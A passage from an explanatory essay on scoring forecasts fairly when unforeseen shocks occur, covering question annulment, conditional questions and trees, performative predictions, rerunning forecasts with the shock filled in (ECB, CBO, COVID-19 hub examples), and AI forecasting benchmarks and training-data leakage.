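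To avoid infinite scores, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, but the penalty for missing a shock is still large. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the log score by 0.009 if the shock doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.3 if it does, so it raises the expected score only when the true risk is below about 0.4%. An evaluator worried about neglected risks therefore has good reason to prefer the log score. But if the evaluator then annuls the questions on which the shock occurred, a forecast of 0% becomes perfect under either score.

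### Was the shock foreseeable?

Annulling a question does less harm when the shock was very unlikely. In the summit example, dropping the war cases moves the best report by 0.85 times the probability of war. That shift is 0.085 when the probability is 10%, but less than 0.001, too little to matter, when it is 0.1%. So an evaluator who wants to annul a question should first show that almost nobody could have given the shock a meaningful probability.

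The evaluator also has to count the shocks that didn't happen but would have been excused if they had. With a hundred unrelated kinds of shock, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%. Excusing all of them can distort the scores as much as excusing the war.

The most direct evidence is what other people thought at the time. Prediction markets are useful here because the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is a rough probability. The evaluator needs to know the price when the forecaster spoke and what the contract covered. In February 2026 Kalshi, a US prediction market, had a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date. After his death on February 28, Kalshi settled it at 39.5%, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*. But trading had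 continued amid unconfirmed reports, and InGame reports that Kalshi announced odds of 68%. A price from those hours would partly measure news of the shock. The earlier prices didn't measure the risk of his death either, because Kalshi's rules excluded death as a way of winning.

Prices for such events may become scarcer. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* reports that in December 2026 the US derivatives regulator approved a process that lets it block contracts on war and assassination.

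If there is no usable price, the evaluator can look at how often shocks of the same class have occurred. The result depends heavily on how broadly the evaluator defines the class, because almost any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail. Forecasters can estimate how often a broad class of shock will occur without identifying the next case. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which both superforecasters and subject experts expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Even if a kind of shock hasn't happened in 30 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

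Another approach is to ask whether the evidence then available could have supported the right answer. Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, built a measure of this for a benchmark of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each news article published before a question settled, they estimate how much the reported event raised the probability of the true answer:

P(true answer | the event is made to happen) − P(true answer | the event is prevented).

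A language model supplies the probabilities under simplifying assumptions. One is that news events affect one another directly only within 30 days. A question counts as "inferable" if at least one article scores above 0.7. This rule left 612 questions in the main benchmark and 43 outside it. To check the rule, Tao and colleagues gave a model the 20 highest-scoring articles for each question. Its Brier score improved by 0.084 on the inferable questions and by only 0.018 on the others.

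The measure is flawed as a way to excuse shocks because its formula contains the true answer. Suppose the news supports a 90% chance on each of a hundred questions, and ten of them go the other way. A filter that looks for articles supporting what happened will tend to discard those ten. On the remaining ninety, a forecaster who says 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who correctly says 90% gets 0.01. On all hundred, their scores are 0.10 and 0.09. The check is also partly circular, because the articles it supplies were ranked using the answer. An evaluator could avoid both problems by measuring how far the articles move the probability in either direction before anyone knows the outcome.

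### Four surprises about AI

The 2022 tournament is also a good test case, because its participants badly underestimated AI. They forecast results on three benchmarks: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

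| Milestone | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All four, at most | 1 in 43 | 1 in 12 |

The same improvements in language models help with all four tasks, so the milestones are not independent. If they were, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and would be hard to defend. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, so the forecasts are consistent with a joint probability of up to 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The joint probability would reach that limit if rapid general progress were the only way to reach Olympiad gold and made the other three milestones certain. The experts' advantage also shrinks. Under independence,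 the results are 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but only about four times as likely if both groups' joint probabilities are at their upper limits.

The superforecasters would have a weak case for throwing out the AI questions on the grounds that rapid progress was an unforeseeable shock, because experts in the same tournament gave the milestones two to four times the probability that they did. *AI forecasting two years in* recounts that an earlier set of forecasts, which its author evaluated in 2022, had already underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. Forecasts made much later don't show whether the progress was foreseeable at the time. On a MATH question that Barnett (2021) posted on Metaculus, the community forecast shown is 0.95 and the result was 0.948, but participants could keep updating until the beginning of 2025.

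Focusing on these four questions also creates a selection problem, because they stand out for how they turned out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions that had settled. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Anyone who always predicts fast technological progress will look very skilled if judged only on the AI questions. The four forecasts should stay in the record, but the margin of error should be calculated as if they were closer to one surprise than four.

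### Defective questions and wrong answers

Annulment is still necessary when a question has no answer. Metaculus settles a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them. If a summit is cancelled, "Will the summit take place?" needs neither, because the answer is no. But a government shutdown can leave a question without an answer by stopping an agency from collecting the data the question relies on. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automatically generated questions, and one had to be annulled for this reason. Another two named sources that didn't publish the required data. From this they estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

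The written rules leave some room for dispute. Metaculus also annuls questions when events overturn a "key assumption", which could cover many shocks if the administrators interpret the term broadly. It advises question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. It also warns against questions that can realistically end only in "yes" or an annulment. For such questions, k₀ = 0 in the formula for q, so the best report is 1 whatever the forecaster believes.

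Khamenei's death shows how much a question's wording matters. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* compares how four platforms handled it. Kalshi used the last price before his death, under a rule it had published from the start. Traders could take that rule into account, which they can't do with an exclusion invented afterwards. Kalshi later reimbursed net losses. PredictIt settled "yes" on whether he would leave office by May 1, and Gemini settled "no" on whether he would remain. On Polymarket, death counted, but traders argued over whether there had been a "consensus of credible reporting" by the deadline of February 28. More than $115 million had been bet on that contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026). A benchmark that collects questions from several platforms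 can therefore give the same belief about the same event different scores.

Evaluators also sometimes record the wrong answer. Bosse and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and found that the automatic system had recorded one "no" as "yes" and one "yes" as "no", and had missed two annulments. They estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Such errors hardly affect a comparison between forecasts of 40% and 60%, but they can make a test of rare events unreliable. If 1% of the questions that should be "no" are recorded as "yes", false shocks are as common as real shocks that have a 1% probability. The log score is affected most, since one clerical error can worsen a confident forecaster's score as much as a real shock can.

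Metaculus changes a settlement if it later proves wrong given the information available at the time. An evaluator should do the same without waiting for complaints. Forecasters mostly complain about errors that hurt their scores, so correcting only the disputed answers is another way of selecting by outcome. Checking a random sample avoids this. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, checking took an average of 13 minutes per question.

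## How can a conditional question keep a shock out of the score?

An evaluator can keep a war out of the score by stating the condition in advance: "If no war breaks out before the date of the summit, will the summit take place?" If a war does break out, nobody gets a score. Annulling the war cases excludes the same forecasts, but it changes the question after forecasters have answered it. When forecasters know the condition in advance, they can give the probability for the peaceful case alone.

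A and B now both forecast 0.95. A's forecast was already 0.95, and B gets there by leaving out the risk of war, which had lowered its overall forecast to 0.865. Each expects a Brier score of 0.0475 on the summits that count, so ignoring the war no longer gives A an advantage over B. Each summit that counts is separate evidence, as it is under annulment.

### Why honesty is still the best policy

Let c be the probability that the condition holds, and p the probability of the event if it does. A forecaster who reports q can expect the question to add this much to their total Brier score:

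c × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

This is the formula from the original proof multiplied by c, so the best report is still q = p, where p is now the probability of the event given the condition. The same argument works for any proper score. A given error worsens the score less on average than it would on an ordinary question, because the forecast is scored only when the condition holds.

The proof assumes that the forecaster can't influence c. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy made a similar assumption in a 1956 paper, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can affect the event. The assumption is safe for most benchmarks, since a model that answers test questions about summits can't affect whether a war starts, but it can fail when somebody acts on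 the forecasts.

### Scoring the shock separately

B deserves some credit for seeing that a war was possible, but the conditional question gives none. The evaluator can give that credit by also asking, "Will a war break out before the date of the summit?" Everyone gets a score on that question, whether or not a war breaks out.

Under the log score, the two questions fit together exactly. The probability of a war and a failed summit is the probability of the war times the probability that the summit fails given the war. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log score of the combined forecast is

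−ln P(war or not) − ln P(summit or not, given war or not).

Suppose B gives the war a 10% chance and another forecaster gives it 1%. Both give the summit a 95% chance without a war and a 10% chance with one.

| What happens | True chance | Shock term, forecast of 10% | Shock term, forecast of 1% | Outcome term, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war, summit held | 85.5% | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| No war, summit fails | 4.5% | 0.105 | 0.010 | 2.996 |
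| War, summit held | 1% | 2.303 | 4.605 | 2.303 |
| War, summit fails | 9% | 2.303 | 4.605 | 0.105 |

If the war comes and the summit fails, B's total is 2.41 and the other forecaster's is 4.71. The whole difference comes from the shock term. Both did well on the summit question because they thought the summit would probably fail if war came. Averaged over all four cases, B does better by 0.14.

The split matters most when one war disrupts many events. Suppose a war threatens a hundred summits, then breaks out and stops 90 of them. If the evaluator scores a hundred ordinary forecasts, the forecaster who said 1% ends up about 74 points behind B for a single misjudgment about the war. Scoring the war once, and then the hundred summits given the war, reduces the gap to 2.3 points.

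The Brier score of a combined forecast doesn't split this way. An evaluator who prefers the Brier score can still ask both questions and add up the scores. Honest reporting is still the forecaster's best strategy, but the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each question.

### Clauses, pairs and trees

In a conditional pair, forecasters give one probability for an outcome if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. An "if no war" clause covers only one of those cases. Metaculus calls the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child". In one of its examples, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have at least 5% of the search engine market in March 2024, and the child was about a decline in the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet. Two people can agree on how likely each event is but disagree about how the two are related, which only the conditional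 forecasts would reveal. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a number or a date, such as when people will reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX reaches orbit.

The idea is older than these platforms. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade on who would win the Republican presidential nomination and, separately, on each party's share of the vote if a particular candidate were nominated. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) argues that a party could use such prices when choosing its candidate. But only the prices for the actual nominee, Bob Dole, could be compared with an election result.

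A conditional tree links several conditions that lead to one final outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method for the Forecasting Research Institute. The final outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, named events along the way that would change it substantially, and estimated what it would be if each event happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

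Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list of questions. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, and 11 experts answered random subsets of them. If someone's probabilities contradicted one another, the survey software prompted them to revise.

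McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question was by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. In the summit example, B's expected log score is 0.396 before learning whether there will be a war and 0.211 after, so the answer would remove 47% of the uncertainty.

No question about AI came close to that. For the superforecasters, the most informative AI question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, which scored 6.3%. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like banking, voting or the internet by 2030. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and nine of the 13 scored higher. Among questions due to settle by 2030, those from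 the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. The researchers had screened most of the interview questions for informativeness, partly with the help of the same eight superforecasters, but had chosen the popular questions for the size of their audience. A single strong opinion could also raise a question's average a lot. The measure depends on how much people expect to change their minds, which the researchers can check only as the questions resolve. The measure still helps an evaluator choose conditions, because it identifies events that are likely enough and important enough to upset a forecast.

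The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of it. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a small trial at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the people in the room wrote questions that would help to answer a harder one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Without knowing who had written which, the other half judged these questions alongside others by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. On average, they found the model's questions more informative.

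### Writing a good condition

A condition should be something that people can observe and agree on. People would argue over whether a condition like "if relations stay normal" had been met. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers imagine cases in which a question would settle "yes" or "no" against its intended meaning. Their question about AI shutting people out counts, among other things, an asset freeze that lasts over a year and affects at least 1% of a country's population.

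The condition also needs an end date, preferably no later than the outcome's. Suppose a question about a June summit says "if no war breaks out this year". Cancelling the summit might lead to war in the autumn, so a year without war would be evidence that the summit had gone ahead. The score would still be proper, but forecasters would have to account for this evidence, and the question would no longer measure the summit's chance of going ahead if peace held until June.

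The evaluator should be able to settle the condition without looking at the outcome. Molly rules out conditions that share their criteria with the final question. An extreme example is "if nothing prevents the summit", for which the right forecast is always 100%. If someone decides whether a border clash counted as a "war" after seeing that the summit failed, they are again choosing cases by their result. It's safer to name a source in advance and have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts or the outcome decide whether the condition was met.

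### Rare branches and unnamed shocks

A forecast of what will happen if a war starts is scored only if one does. Suppose someone thinks a summit has a 30% chance of surviving a war when the true chance is 10%. Confirming that error takes about 71 summits with a war. If each summit has an independent 10% risk of war, the evaluator must ask about roughly 700 summits to get 71 with a war.

The evaluator can get some indirect evidence about the rare branch by also asking for an overall forecast. B gives the summit an 86.5% chance overall and a 95% chance if there is no war, and gives war a 10% chance. These forecasts imply that the summit has a 10% chance if there is a war. But this calculation is fragile, because raising the overall forecast by one percentage point raises the implied figure by ten. For most purposes it's better to accept that the rare branch will remain largely untested. The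 evaluator can still score the war question and the forecasts for the 90% of summits that no war affected.

Shocks that nobody named in advance are harder to exclude, because an "if no war" clause doesn't cover an earthquake or the death of a president. The evaluator can add more clauses, but five independent conditions that each hold 90% of the time leave 59% of the questions to score. A catch-all clause about "extraordinary events" would lose fewer questions, but somebody would have to decide afterwards what counted as extraordinary. Conditional questions therefore work best for a few large, recognisable risks. Other shocks stay in the score unless the evaluator can rerun the forecast with the shock included.

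### A conditional probability isn't an effect

B's forecasts can all be right even if preventing the war would not make the summit any more likely. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the two governments are on hostile terms. If they are, war follows two times in three, and the summit has a 10% chance whether or not there is a war. If relations are good, there is no war and the summit always takes place. The chance of war is then 10%, and the chance of the summit is 95% without a war and 10% with one, exactly as B forecast. But the war has no effect on the summit, so a mediator who prevented it would leave the summit's chance at 86.5% rather than raising it to 95%.

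*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes this objection to futarchy, a proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. In its example, people bet on Tesla's share price in two markets. One cancels all bets unless the company fires Elon Musk, and the other cancels them unless he stays. The circumstances in which a board fires its chief executive can also affect the share price, so the gap between the markets doesn't measure the effect of firing him, and a higher price in the first market isn't necessarily a reason to do it.

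The conditional-tree study raises the same problem, since McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in a tree to be causal. On average, the experts thought extinction 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting and the like by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised, because such a warning might lead governments to take the danger seriously and reduce it. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another study, a largely overlapping group gave a lower risk of catastrophe if AI caused escalating disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave. An event can both be evidence that AI is dangerous and lead to better precautions, and a conditional forecast combines the two effects.

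Comparisons between forecasters are still valid, because they all answer the same conditional question, but what those comparisons measure changes. In the version with hostile governments, dropping the war cases removes two-thirds of the cases in which relations were bad, so recognising hostility improves a forecaster's score less.

### When the forecast decides what happens

Conditional questions can help when people act on a forecast. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, every overall forecast is wrong, but separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing can both be right.

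Scoring that pair raises a new problem, because the forecaster now influences which branch the evaluator sees. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker can choose one of two projects, with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker picks the first project and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% and 25%, the decision-maker picks the second project and the expected score is better, at about 0.19. The false 20% forecast is never tested, and the decision-maker ends up with the worse project.

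Markets have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to market prices. The prices imply a two-thirds chance for solar and a 40% chance for wind. The last trader knows that solar's real chance is one-third and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, the solar market is void and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader expects a reward for correcting the solar price.

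Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The evaluator must also divide each score by the probability with which the selected option was chosen. The table applies this to the two projects.

| How the decision-maker chooses and scores | Honest forecaster's expected Brier score | Dishonest forecaster's expected Brier score |
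|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher forecast | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Picks the higher forecast 90% of the time | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Same, and divides the score by the chance of the choice | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Randomising alone isn't enough, because the false forecast is tested only 10% of the time. Dividing the score by the probability of the choice corrects for this, and the expected penalty for lying is then 0.09, the square of the error. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

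The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take the option that looks worse. The chance of this can be tiny, but if it is 0.1%, the evaluator has to multiply the score by 1,000 when it happens, which adds a lot of luck.

Each way to avoid randomising has a drawback. Boeken and colleagues discuss rewarding the forecaster for how well the chosen option turns out, which removes the reason to steer the decision-maker towards a worse one. But several forecasts can then earn the same reward, so the score alone is a poor test of accuracy. They also propose subtracting an estimate of the irreducible randomness, since the dishonest forecaster gained by steering towards a project whose result was easier to predict. In the example of the two projects, lying would then neither help nor hurt the forecaster. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests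 having experts forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option, so the method depends on how well the stand-in reflects those consequences.

### Can AI systems forecast conditionally?

A forecaster's conditional forecasts should agree with their overall forecast. If a model assigns a 10% chance to the war, a 95% chance to the summit without a war and a 10% chance to the summit with one, its overall forecast for the summit should be 86.5%. If its overall forecast is 92% instead, it has underweighted the war in that forecast. An evaluator can find such contradictions before anyone knows the outcome, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes several checks of this kind for conditional probabilities.

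Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a similar test on seven recent models. Each problem contained records, such as the track records of news sources or a log of symptoms from a faulty machine. Potash asked each model, in separate conversations, for the overall probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. Potash then measured the gap between the overall answer and the one implied by the parts, using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the summit example, the gap would be 0.58.

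GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.12, or less than two percentage points each. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.37. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency remained when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove it. All seven models tended to be less accurate where their answers were less consistent. They did much better on causal questions that supplied a full table of counts. Nearly all their answers to those questions about the effect of imposing a treatment agreed with their own figures for the parts.

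A conditional forecast should also match the forecast the forecaster would give after learning that the condition had been met. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, partly in an invented world of proteins where the right answers could be calculated. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally broke the rules of probability. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula existed.

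These tests use problems whose probabilities can be calculated, so a model could pass them and still misjudge how a real war would affect a real summit. Some evidence from real events suggests that splitting a question up can help. When Bosse and colleagues split forecasting questions into smaller ones, though not necessarily conditional ones, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Potash's results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. When Gemini's direct answer clearly disagreed with the figure built from the parts, the built figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

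## Can a failed forecast be rerun with the shock filled in?

A conditional question covers only the shocks that someone named in advance. For other shocks, an evaluator can rerun the forecast afterward with the facts the forecaster lacked and see how much of the error disappears. This works best when a model made the forecast, because people can't forget what happened next.

The evaluator leaves the forecasting model unchanged, replaces its assumptions about outside events with what happened, and runs it again. The difference between the original forecast and the rerun is the error due to those assumptions, and the remaining error is the difference between the rerun and the outcome.

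Suppose a model predicts inflation as 1.5% plus a tenth of the percentage rise in energy prices.

| | Rise in energy prices | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 5% (assumed) | 2.0% |
| Rerun | 40% (actual) | 5.5% |
| Outcome | 40% | 7.0% |

The original forecast was 5 points too low. The wrong energy price accounts for 3.5 of those points, and the other 1.5 may reflect other shocks as well as faults in the model. A small remainder wouldn't prove skill. A model that predicted 1.25% plus 0.15 times the rise in energy prices would have made the same original forecast, but its rerun would give 7.25%. The whole error would seem to come from energy prices, even if the model exaggerated their effect.

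Successful forecasts need rerunning too. If inflation had been 2.0% despite the jump in energy prices, the original forecast would have looked perfect, but the rerun would have been 3.5 points too high. An evaluator who reruns only the failures corrects for bad luck but not for good luck.

### Energy prices and tariffs

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes this kind of breakdown for its inflation projections. Its staff base their assumptions about future energy prices on the futures market, where traders agree today on prices for later delivery. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) attributed about three-quarters of the staff's errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy. In the first quarter of 2022, inflation was 2.0 percentage points above the December projection, the largest one-quarter-ahead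 error since the projections began in 1998. Wrong assumptions and related errors in energy inflation accounted for 1.6 of those points.

The three-quarters figure probably makes the staff's forecasting look better than it was. Chahad and colleagues used rules of thumb taken from the ECB's models, such as how much a given rise in oil prices adds to inflation, rather than rerunning the whole model. They then attributed to "gas and electricity prices" any error in consumer energy prices that oil and exchange rates couldn't explain. That category includes mistakes about how fast wholesale prices reach consumers, which are faults in the forecasting method. In some countries, electricity price rises reached consumers almost at once, instead of after the usual three to twelve months.

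Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues found in *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (2023) that the share of the error that assumptions couldn't explain rose to 50% in the third quarter of 2022 and almost 100% in the fourth. But the total error had shrunk back to its pre-pandemic range by the fourth quarter, so the rising share doesn't by itself show a collapse in skill. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the remaining error as well as its share.

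*The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic, 2025) reports a full rerun starting from December 2021, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. The official projection from that month was nearly 8 percentage points too low for inflation at the end of 2022. Angelini and colleagues gave one of the ECB's models the actual path of energy and food prices, interest rates, government spending and other assumptions. Energy and food prices explained about 70% of the error. But the consumer prices of energy and food are part of the inflation index, so the inputs included some of the inflation the model was supposed to forecast.

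Most of the remaining error came from other prices, which rose more than the model predicted. When Angelini and colleagues strengthened the model's link between energy and other prices, the average error in inflation excluding energy and food fell by about 60%. This change may help the ECB improve the model, but it doesn't count in favour of the original forecast, because the researchers chose it after seeing the outcome.

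In January 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, assumed that the tariffs in effect on January 17 would stay in place. The new administration then raised them, and customs duties brought in $114 billion more than projected. CBO (2026) reports that the year's deficit was $101 billion smaller than projected, but $13 billion larger than projected if customs duties are left out.

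Leaving out customs duties is cruder than rerunning the forecast with the tariffs included, because tariffs also affect income taxes and other revenue. The remaining $13 billion error makes the forecast look better than it was, because CBO underestimated non-customs revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

An evaluator must also decide which inputs count as assumptions. The ECB counts a wrong interest rate as a wrong assumption, but CBO counts it as its own error. CBO (2017) examined its March 2015 projection of federal spending in 2016. After adding $49 billion for laws that Congress passed later, CBO found that the projection was $104 billion too high. It attributed $51 billion to its economic forecast, largely because interest rates were lower than it had expected, and $54 billion to "technical" causes such as overestimating health insurance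 subsidies.

CBO calls its split imperfect, partly because the categories interact. Suppose a war alone would add 3 points to inflation and a parts shortage alone would add 1, but both together add 5. If the evaluator fills in the war first, the war accounts for 3 points and the shortage for 2. If the evaluator fills in the shortage first, the shortage accounts for 1 point and the war for 4. The evaluator can report both orders or average them.

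### Choosing the scenario that came true

If forecasters covered several scenarios beforehand, the evaluator can pick the closest one instead of rerunning the forecast. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked research teams to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths under four scenarios at a time. A typical set combined high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 rounds of these projections. They selected the scenarios closest to what happened and dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant had become dominant. Such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection on average. These two steps left only 31% of the weekly scenario projections.

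If the models were sound, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should have been the most accurate, but they were in only 57% of comparisons. In the rest, projections with less realistic assumptions did as well or better, so the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The teams' combined projections were also too confident, since their 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases only 79% of the time.

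The Delta wave of 2021 shows how a forecast can fail even when its assumptions about the shock are good. The scenarios covered the right range for how contagious Delta was, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including changes in people's behaviour and vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast.

Choosing the scenario afterwards gives the hub several attempts where an ordinary forecaster gets one. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this could "tip the scales" and suggest rerunning the models with the observed data might be a better test.

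### Rerunning an AI forecaster

An evaluator can easily rerun a language model's forecast by stating the shock in the prompt. Suppose war breaks out and the summit fails. The evaluator asks A and B the original question again, adding only that war broke out on a certain date. If both now forecast 0.10, their Brier scores improve from 0.9025 and 0.7482 to 0.01. A model that still forecasts 0.60 scores 0.36, and missing information about the war no longer explains the error. Some luck remains in the rerun, since one summit in ten still succeeds after war breaks out.

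The evaluator should keep the model version, the instructions and the cutoff date for news the same. Answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator should ask the question several times with the shock and several times without it. If the runs without the shock don't give roughly the original forecast, something other than the shock has changed.

The wording of the added shock can reveal the outcome. "War disrupted diplomatic travel" reveals more than "war broke out". Even a neutral sentence is a hint, because an evaluator is unlikely to mention a war that made no difference. Evaluators can measure this effect by adding real events unrelated to the summit to some of the prompts and checking whether those also change the forecast.

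### Replaying the news

Replay environments avoid such summaries by giving the AI system the news articles themselves, in the order they appeared. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) covers January to March 2026. It has 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, and a searchable archive of 7.36 million news articles. Each simulated day, the system can search everything published so far and revise its forecasts. It must think of the possible answers itself and give each a probability. *FutureSim* scores these forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the score for not answering and −1 is the score for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

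GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right about 25% of the time. The models with downloadable weights all scored below zero when run with their standard software, so they would have done better by not answering. Goel and colleagues also varied what information GPT-5.5 received and when.

| Conditions for GPT-5.5 | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| No new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
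| New articles every day | 24.8% |
| Each question asked afresh one day before it settles | 31.2% |

Access to the daily news raised the system's score by about 7 points. Asking each question separately, with all the news but no earlier forecast, added another 6, so the system had failed to make full use of the news while following hundreds of questions at once. Most of its answers were still wrong a day before the event, when missing news was a much less plausible explanation.

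In another test, Goel and colleagues started every model from the weakest model's forecasts. As questions settled, the models learned that these forecasts were doing badly, but none recovered enough to reach a score of zero. An evaluator who reruns a forecast should therefore start a new conversation and leave out the model's earlier answer.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the forecast dates in advance so that every model answers the same question with the same news available. Its environment has 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million articles. It tests 12 models on 230 of the events, from March to May 2026, using the 0-to-2 Brier score, where lower is better. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's prices at the time and 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. Traders may have had information that the archive lacked.

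All 12 models made better forecasts when they had access to the news. Between one forecast date and the next, the average score improved by 0.071 where the models had recorded the most new evidence and by 0.007 where they had recorded the least. An evaluator could use the same design to compare forecasts made just before and just after the news of a shock.

However, Ye and colleagues removed events for which market prices already implied near certainty in the answer that proved correct, while events with near certainty in a wrong answer could stay in. This mild selection by outcome makes well-founded confidence look worse than it was.

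Both environments work because a forecast doesn't change the news. If the AI system's actions could affect events, the evaluator would have to simulate what happened next, as in tests of AI planners.

### How the answer leaks in

A rerun is unfair if the model has had access to the outcome. A model trained on reports of the failed summit will forecast failure as soon as the prompt mentions the war, and the evaluator will mistake memory for skill. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways later information can reach a model.

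First, the model's training data may cover later events. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, but these dates are unreliable. OpenAI's documentation gave October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the following month. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that the answer could have been a guess, because in October the press had already discussed a visit. It is safest to use only events after the model's release, or at least a few months after the stated date. For a rerun, this means using the old model, because a newer one may have been trained on reports of the shock.

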